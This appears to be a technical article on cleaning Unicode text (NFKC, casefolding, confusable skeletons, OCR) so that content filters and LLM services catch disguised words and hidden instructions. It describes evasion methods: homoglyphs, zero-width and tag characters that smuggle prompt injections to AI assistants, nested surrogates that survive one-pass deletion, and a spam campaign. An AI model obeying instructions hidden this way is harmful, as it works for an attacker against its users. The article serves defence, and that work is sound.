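NFKC does this too, and also replaces compatibility characters, which are style or layout variants of other characters, such as bold, circled and full-width letters. For example, it turns 𝐛𝐫𝐞𝐚𝐝 into "bread". It doesn't change Cyrillic о, which the standard treats as a separate letter rather than a variant of Latin o. It also doesn't change most upside-down text, because writers build it from phonetic symbols such as ɐ, which have no formal link to the letters they resemble.

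In addition to applying NFKC, NFKC_Casefold removes the difference between capital and small letters and deletes default-ignorable characters, which should be invisible in software that doesn't specifically support them. These include zero-width characters, tag characters, variation selectors and direction controls. A program can also delete these characters without changing anything else.

The skeleton comes from *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Technical Standard 39), the Unicode Consortium's standard on spoofing. To compute it, as paultendo explains in *confusable detection without nfkc*, a program separates accents from letters, deletes default-ignorable characters, and then looks up a prototype for each remaining character. A prototype is the character or short string that represents a group of lookalikes in the Consortium's file. Cyrillic о and Latin o have the same prototype,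 o.

| Example | NFC | NFKC | NFKC_Casefold | Deleting default-ignorables | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic о | kept | kept | kept | kept | becomes o |
| Zero-width space | kept | kept | deleted | deleted | deleted |
| Tag copy of A | kept | kept | deleted | deleted | deleted |
| Variation selector 16 | kept | kept | deleted | deleted | deleted |
| Right-to-left override | kept | kept | deleted | deleted | deleted |
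| Mathematical bold a | kept | becomes a | becomes a | kept | becomes a |
| "b r e a d" | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |

NFKC doesn't delete invisible characters, so developers can't rely on it for that. NFKC_Casefold handles every family of special characters in the table except homoglyphs. None of these operations rejoins spaced-out letters, because the letters and spaces are ordinary characters that need no conversion.

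Deleting a direction control leaves the letters in their stored order, so the Consortium's standard also includes a version of the skeleton that first puts them in display order.

Both NFC and NFKC also keep accents, which Mindgard added to letters to get past Microsoft's filters. A filter can separate the accents from the letters and delete them, but this changes words in many languages. In German, schön ("beautiful") would become schon ("already").

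### Why a skeleton can't replace the text

The prototypes serve only for comparison. The letters "rn" resemble an m in many fonts, so the prototype of m is "rn", and "modem" and "modern" both have the skeleton "rnodern". This match helps a registrar block names that imitate existing ones, but a language model given the skeleton would receive a misspelled word.

In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, paultendo quotes the standard's warning that skeletons are "not suitable for display to users". The standard also has a narrower purpose than content filtering, because it deals with identifiers, such as web addresses and account names, where an operator can forbid most characters. In version 18, dated 27 August 2026, the Unicode Consortium notes that keeping a character out of identifiers doesn't affect its use in general text.

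A content filter can still use skeletons if it converts its list of forbidden words in the same way. The entry "milk" becomes "rnilk", and so does "milk" spelled with a lookalike i. But the filter then confuses different words that look alike. If its list contained "modem", it would also catch "modern", and if the list contained "cop", it would catch the Russian word сор, which means litter.

The lookalike file and NFKC also map 31 characters differently, according to paultendo. One is the long s of old printing, ſ, which NFKC replaces with s, the letter it represents, and the skeleton replaces with f, the letter it resembles. "ſalt" therefore becomes "salt" if NFKC runs first and "falt" if the skeleton does. Paultendo first treated this as a problem for systems that run NFKC before a lookalike check, but then found that almost no system does so. The programming language Rust uses NFC, for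 example, and the web framework Django doesn't normalize at all. A content filter has more reason to combine the two, because it has to handle styled letters as well as lookalikes, and for that purpose NFKC should come first.

### How much survives

In *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured what remains of text watermarks after different kinds of cleaning. These watermarks are hidden marks that show where a text came from, made by replacing some characters with lookalikes and inserting invisible ones. People evading filters use the same characters, so the study also indicates which disguises survive cleaning.

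The researchers measured how much hidden information a text can carry. If a letter can appear in k forms, the choice among them carries log₂ k bits. For example, a letter with plain, Cyrillic, bold and full-width forms can carry two bits. NFKC turns the bold and full-width forms into the plain one, which leaves two forms and one bit. The lookalike table merges the Cyrillic form as well.

Invisible characters add about 2.3 bits per character, because each gap between letters can hold nothing or one of four zero-width characters. English text had a total capacity of 7.09 bits per character, of which 4.78 came from replacing characters and the rest from inserting them.

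The study covered 40 language varieties in 24 scripts. The table gives the average share of capacity that remained.

| Cleaning | Capacity left |
|---|---|
| NFC | 99% |
| Detecting words with mixed scripts and removing the foreign characters | 93% |
| NFKC | 83% |
| Lookalike table, with invisible characters kept | 68% |
| NFC and deletion of zero-width characters | 51% |
| Full skeleton | 19% |

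The figure for NFKC combines two kinds of pair. NFKC removed 96% of the pairs in which one character was a compatibility variant of the other, but only 7% of the pairs from different scripts, such as Latin and Cyrillic a. It also had less effect on the scripts of South and Southeast Asia, which kept 77% to 91% of the capacity from replaced characters, compared with 55% to 61% for languages in the Latin alphabet, because Unicode has few styled variants of Asian letters for NFKC to remove.

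When Nemecek and colleagues applied the full skeleton and also replaced compatibility characters and unusual spaces, a detector that had the secret key could no longer find the watermark in any of the 40 languages. This is the best evidence that thorough cleaning works against the characters it covers. Their capacity totals excluded variation selectors and 1,207 characters that each resemble a string of several others, and they did not insert tag characters.

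The percentages don't measure how well a filter is protected. Removing most of a watermark's signal defeats it, but a filter can still miss a disguised word if a single altered letter survives in the right place. The remaining 19% of the capacity could therefore give an evader plenty of choice.

### Errors in putting the rules to work

A service that sends one copy of a message to its filter and another to the model has to decide which copy to clean. If someone splits "bread" with a zero-width space, cleaning the filter's copy is enough, because the filter then finds the whole word. But if someone hides a sentence in tag characters, cleaning only the filter's copy leaves the filter with nothing to flag, while the model still receives the sentence.

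To handle both cases, the service can delete unwanted invisible characters when the message arrives and give the result to both programs. It then applies NFKC_Casefold and the lookalike table to a separate copy that only the filter reads, so it doesn't matter if "milk" turns into "rnilk". An operator who wants to know what a hidden sentence said can convert the tag characters into ordinary letters and screen those as well.

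The order of the steps matters too. Suppose a message contains "bread" written with a mathematical bold capital B, and a filter converts the message to lowercase before applying NFKC. The bold B has no lowercase version in Unicode, so the first step leaves it unchanged. NFKC then turns it into an ordinary capital B, and the search for "bread" fails because the text now contains "Bread". NFKC_Casefold avoids the problem because its definition covers the combined result of normalization and case folding.

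A program that deletes characters in only one pass can leave behind new copies of the characters it was meant to remove. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* (2025) explains how this happens in the programming language Java. Java stores text in 16-bit units, which are too small for a tag character's code point, so each tag character takes two units, a high half and a low half. If an attacker nests one such pair inside another, a single pass deletes the inner pair. The outer halves are then next to each other and form a new tag character, just as deleting "ab" from "aabb" leaves "ab".

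AWS advises developers to repeat the deletion until the text stops changing, and to delete any stray halves. In its sample program, deleting stray halves would be enough, because no new pair can form without them. Repetition is still a good general rule, since deleting anything can bring together the characters on either side of it. AWS's Python sample goes through the text only once, because Python stores whole code points. It also deletes stray halves, because many models can recombine adjacent ones.

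The published Java sample seems to have a bug that few users would notice. It looks for stray halves by checking only the last 16 bits of each code point, so it also deletes legitimate characters whose numbers end in the same range, including some rare Chinese characters and a notation for writing sign languages.

Outdated Unicode tables also cause errors. Nemecek and colleagues took their list of characters from Unicode 17 but used Python's standard normalization library, which had data from Unicode 14. Of the 8,275 code points on the list, 158 were too new for the library, so it could not convert the styled variants among them. A service can therefore apply the right operation and still miss characters newer than its library's data.

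### What ordinary text loses

The zero-width joiner and non-joiner are the hardest invisible characters to delete safely. The Unicode Consortium cites a Persian word that means "a letter" with a non-joiner and "names of" without one. A Malayalam word for an eyewitness is misspelled without its non-joiner. In Sinhala, the name "Sri Lanka" contains a space and a joiner. The name is still legible without the space, but the Consortium calls its appearance without the joiner unacceptable.

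A filter can keep joiners and non-joiners only where they change how the text looks. The Unicode Consortium's rules for identifiers allow a non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise connect, and allow both characters in the fused consonant clusters of Indic scripts. A non-joiner inside "bread" meets neither condition, so the filter can delete it safely. But the Consortium points out that Tamil needs a joiner in only one specific case, so in most of the places where the rules allow one in Tamil, it has no visible effect. An evader writing in Tamil could still insert joiners there.

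Many emoji also depend on invisible characters. The emoji for a woman who works with computers consists of a woman, an invisible joiner and a laptop, so deleting the joiner leaves a woman next to a laptop. Without its variation selector, a red heart may turn into a plain black one. AWS's sample programs also break the three regional flags, a loss AWS considers unimportant for most businesses. Variation selectors matter more in Japanese, where they can specify the exact form of a character in a person's name.

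NFKC damages numbers and technical writing by turning 10⁵ into 105 and x² into x2. Case folding does less damage, but it turns the German ß into ss, so Maße ("dimensions") and Masse ("mass") become the same word. These changes hardly matter in a copy that only the filter reads, but in the text that reaches the model, they could cause a wrong answer to a physics question.

Genuine text also mixes scripts. Boucher observes that people who speak several languages often combine them in a sentence but rarely combine alphabets within a word. A filter can therefore check each word separately and accept "Hello папа", in which the second word is Russian for "dad". Some genuine words do mix scripts, such as the Japanese word for T-shirt, Tシャツ, which starts with a Latin T, so the Consortium's usual setting for this check permits Latin letters with Japanese, Chinese or Korean ones.

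A mixed-script check misses a word written entirely in lookalikes from another alphabet, because the word isn't mixed. Every letter of "cocoa", for example, has a Cyrillic double. If all five letters are replaced, the word still looks English, but the check treats it as an ordinary Cyrillic word. Only a lookalike table can match it to the English one.

Boucher warns that discarding words that mix alphabets would let an attacker make a filter ignore any word by changing one letter. He prefers to stop and raise an alarm or, where that isn't possible, to replace the minority letters with lookalikes from the word's main alphabet.

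### "Funding" with an invisible character inside

In September 2026 Microsoft described how criminals had used tag characters against email filters. Its researchers had written a rule to detect messages with hidden instructions for AI assistants. The rule matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Most of the additional messages advertised business loans and credit lines, and came from about 150 domains with names made up of words such as "capital" and "boost".

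The senders had split words that a filter might look for by inserting a single invisible character, the tag version of a space. "Funding" became "fun" and "ding" with the invisible character between them. Spammers had long done the same with zero-width spaces. The researchers had expected to find hidden instructions but found none. Microsoft thinks research on AI security had made tag characters well known, but it offers no direct evidence of how the senders learned of them.

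The volume peaked at 2.37 million messages on 26 February. It fell almost to zero every weekend, declined gradually during March and dropped sharply after 15 May. The wider campaign began before the senders started using this character and continued after they stopped, so a defence that recognized only this character would have worked for about three months.

The first version of Microsoft's rule matched every message with a tag character, including harmless ones with the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales. Once the rule excluded those three flags, most of the remaining matches came from email-security systems, mailbox providers and researchers forwarding or testing such messages. Their number was low and steady, which made the jump in February easy to notice.

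Microsoft reports that layers of its protection that did not depend on the tag characters flagged over 99% of the messages. Their checks include the reputation of the sender and links, message authentication, and whether the message imitates a known brand. The senders tried to get around the reputation checks by using ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service with a good record, and by spreading the mail over many domains. The busiest domain sent about 30,000 messages on the first day.

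The 99% figure is good evidence for using several kinds of check, but weak evidence about whether splitting the words worked, because a poor sender reputation is enough to flag a message regardless of its text. Measuring the effect of the tag characters would require running the same messages through Microsoft's text classifiers with and without them, and Microsoft reports no such comparison. Its explanation of how the characters might confuse a classifier's tokenizer is plausible, but the report includes no test of it. On a day with 1.3 million messages, the remaining share of under 1% could still be several thousand messages, though the tag rule itself may have caught some of them.

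ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that invisible characters don't change the verdicts of its own moderation system. If that was already true in February, the senders' messages would have got through ActiveCampaign without those characters too, and the characters were useful only against the recipients' filters.

Microsoft's main advice is to "normalize before you match", which means deleting or converting invisible characters before searching for words. It recommends doing the same before an AI assistant reads the mail. Normalizing would restore the word "funding" in the phishing messages and delete the hidden instruction in a prompt injection.

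### Chinese characters in pieces

Lookalike tables work best where one letter stands in for another. In Chinese, a writer can also disguise a character by splitting it, because many characters consist of parts that are characters themselves. For example, 加 ("add") can be written as 力 ("strength") and 口 ("mouth") side by side, or as the similar-looking Japanese letters カ and ロ, much as "cl" can stand in for "d" in English.

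A table that replaces one character with another can't rejoin the two halves. The Consortium's file can represent such cases in principle, as it does with m and "rn", but Nemecek and colleagues describe its coverage of Chinese as sparse. NFKC doesn't rejoin the halves either, since each is a normal character in its own right.

*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models as moderators of Chinese comments disguised with altered characters. The models had to transcribe each comment, work out its intended message and classify it as hostile, abusive, harmless or unclear. Two human annotators who saw the altered characters without context identified the originals in 99.13% of their answers.

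Across 176,916 comparisons of original and altered comments, the alterations raised the share of harmful comments the models missed by 6.1 percentage points and the share of other comments they wrongly called harmful by 4.7 points. Altering the words that made a comment harmful worsened the models' performance more than altering the words around them, and altering both worsened it most.

The disguise changed 24.3% of the models' correct verdicts on the original comments, but overall accuracy fell by only 5 points because some wrong verdicts became right. If accuracy started at about 65%, as it did on a smaller and more balanced set of comments, the models lost about 16 points and regained about 11. The disguise therefore made the verdicts unstable as well as less accurate, which matters to a moderator who needs consistent decisions.

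A warning in the prompt that the text might be disguised helped only slightly. On the balanced set, when the parts came from another script, the models kept 76.2% of their correct verdicts without the warning and 77.6% with it. Cleaning the text cannot fix mistakes that don't come from misreading it. In 26.5% to 38.9% of cases, depending on how strictly Wang and colleagues defined a reading error, a model transcribed the comment and recovered its message well enough but still chose the wrong category.

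### Reading the message as a picture

Optical character recognition (OCR) reads the letters from an image of the message, so it doesn't need rules for individual characters. Microsoft uses it for email, and Boucher tested it on the altered texts from *Bad Characters*.

For each of the four methods, Boucher took 500 texts that had misled Facebook's translation model, rendered them in a particular font and read them with an OCR program trained on that font. This stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordered letters or deletions, and most of those that used homoglyphs. It also lowered the model's BLEU score on unaltered text by 6.2%. BLEU compares a machine's translation with a human one. The OCR program sometimes misread ordinary sentences, and it misread lookalikes more often.

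The service chooses the font and can train the OCR program on it, which makes the font less of a weakness. A bigger limitation is that Boucher created the altered texts to mislead a system without OCR. An attacker who knew about the defence could look for characters that the OCR program misreads but people don't, and the test doesn't show how well OCR would work against such an attacker.

The results for Chinese also suggest caution. When Wang and colleagues gave the models the comments as images instead of text, the models kept 80.7% of their correct verdicts when the comments used parts from another script, up from 76.2%. But for characters split into Chinese parts, which remain split in an image, the figure fell from 83.6% to 78.1%. Fewer models could process images, so the two sets of figures aren't fully comparable.

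OCR also misses invisible text. This is harmless in Boucher's design, because the OCR output replaces the original text and so drops any sentence written in tag characters. But an email filter normally uses OCR only for its own analysis and delivers the original message with the hidden sentence intact. An AI assistant that later summarizes the mailbox may then read it. OCR can handle disguised words, but to remove hidden instructions the service still has to delete the invisible characters from the message itself.

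A service could reduce the computing OCR requires by running it only on messages that contain unusual characters, if it can reliably identify those messages.

### Unusual characters as a warning

Characters used to evade a filter can also expose the attempt. Microsoft argues that, outside flag emoji, tag characters are so rare in ordinary email that their presence strongly suggests abuse. ActiveCampaign says it also treats heavy use of invisible characters as suspicious.

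How useful such a warning is depends on which messages are circulating at the time. Most messages that matched Microsoft's rule in January were harmless, but during the campaign in February, about 96% were phishing messages from the loan advertisers. Microsoft therefore recommends combining the rule with other signs, such as the pattern of the senders' names.

Other invisible characters are much more common. Nemecek and colleagues found that ordinary text in 22 of their 40 language varieties already contained some of the zero-width characters they wanted to insert. An alarm that reacted to any of these characters would flag normal writing in those 22 varieties. The false alarms would mainly affect people who write in scripts that need joiners, and an English-speaking tester might never notice one.

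Wang and colleagues warn against treating odd writing as a sign of harm. People mix scripts, write in dialect and play with typography for harmless reasons. The warning applies much more to visible oddities than to tag characters, which nobody types by accident. A service could reasonably delete a tag character that isn't part of a flag emoji, give extra scrutiny to a zero-width space inside an English word, and leave a Russian word in an English sentence alone.

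Unusual characters that no one typed can still have an innocent origin. Nemecek and colleagues recount that in April 2025 the education company Rumi noticed two of OpenAI's models putting narrow no-break spaces into their long answers. OpenAI said the spaces were a side effect of training, not a secret watermark as some people had thought. The spaces survived copying into another document, so a filter that blocked every message with an unusual space would have blocked users who pasted in text from the models' answers.
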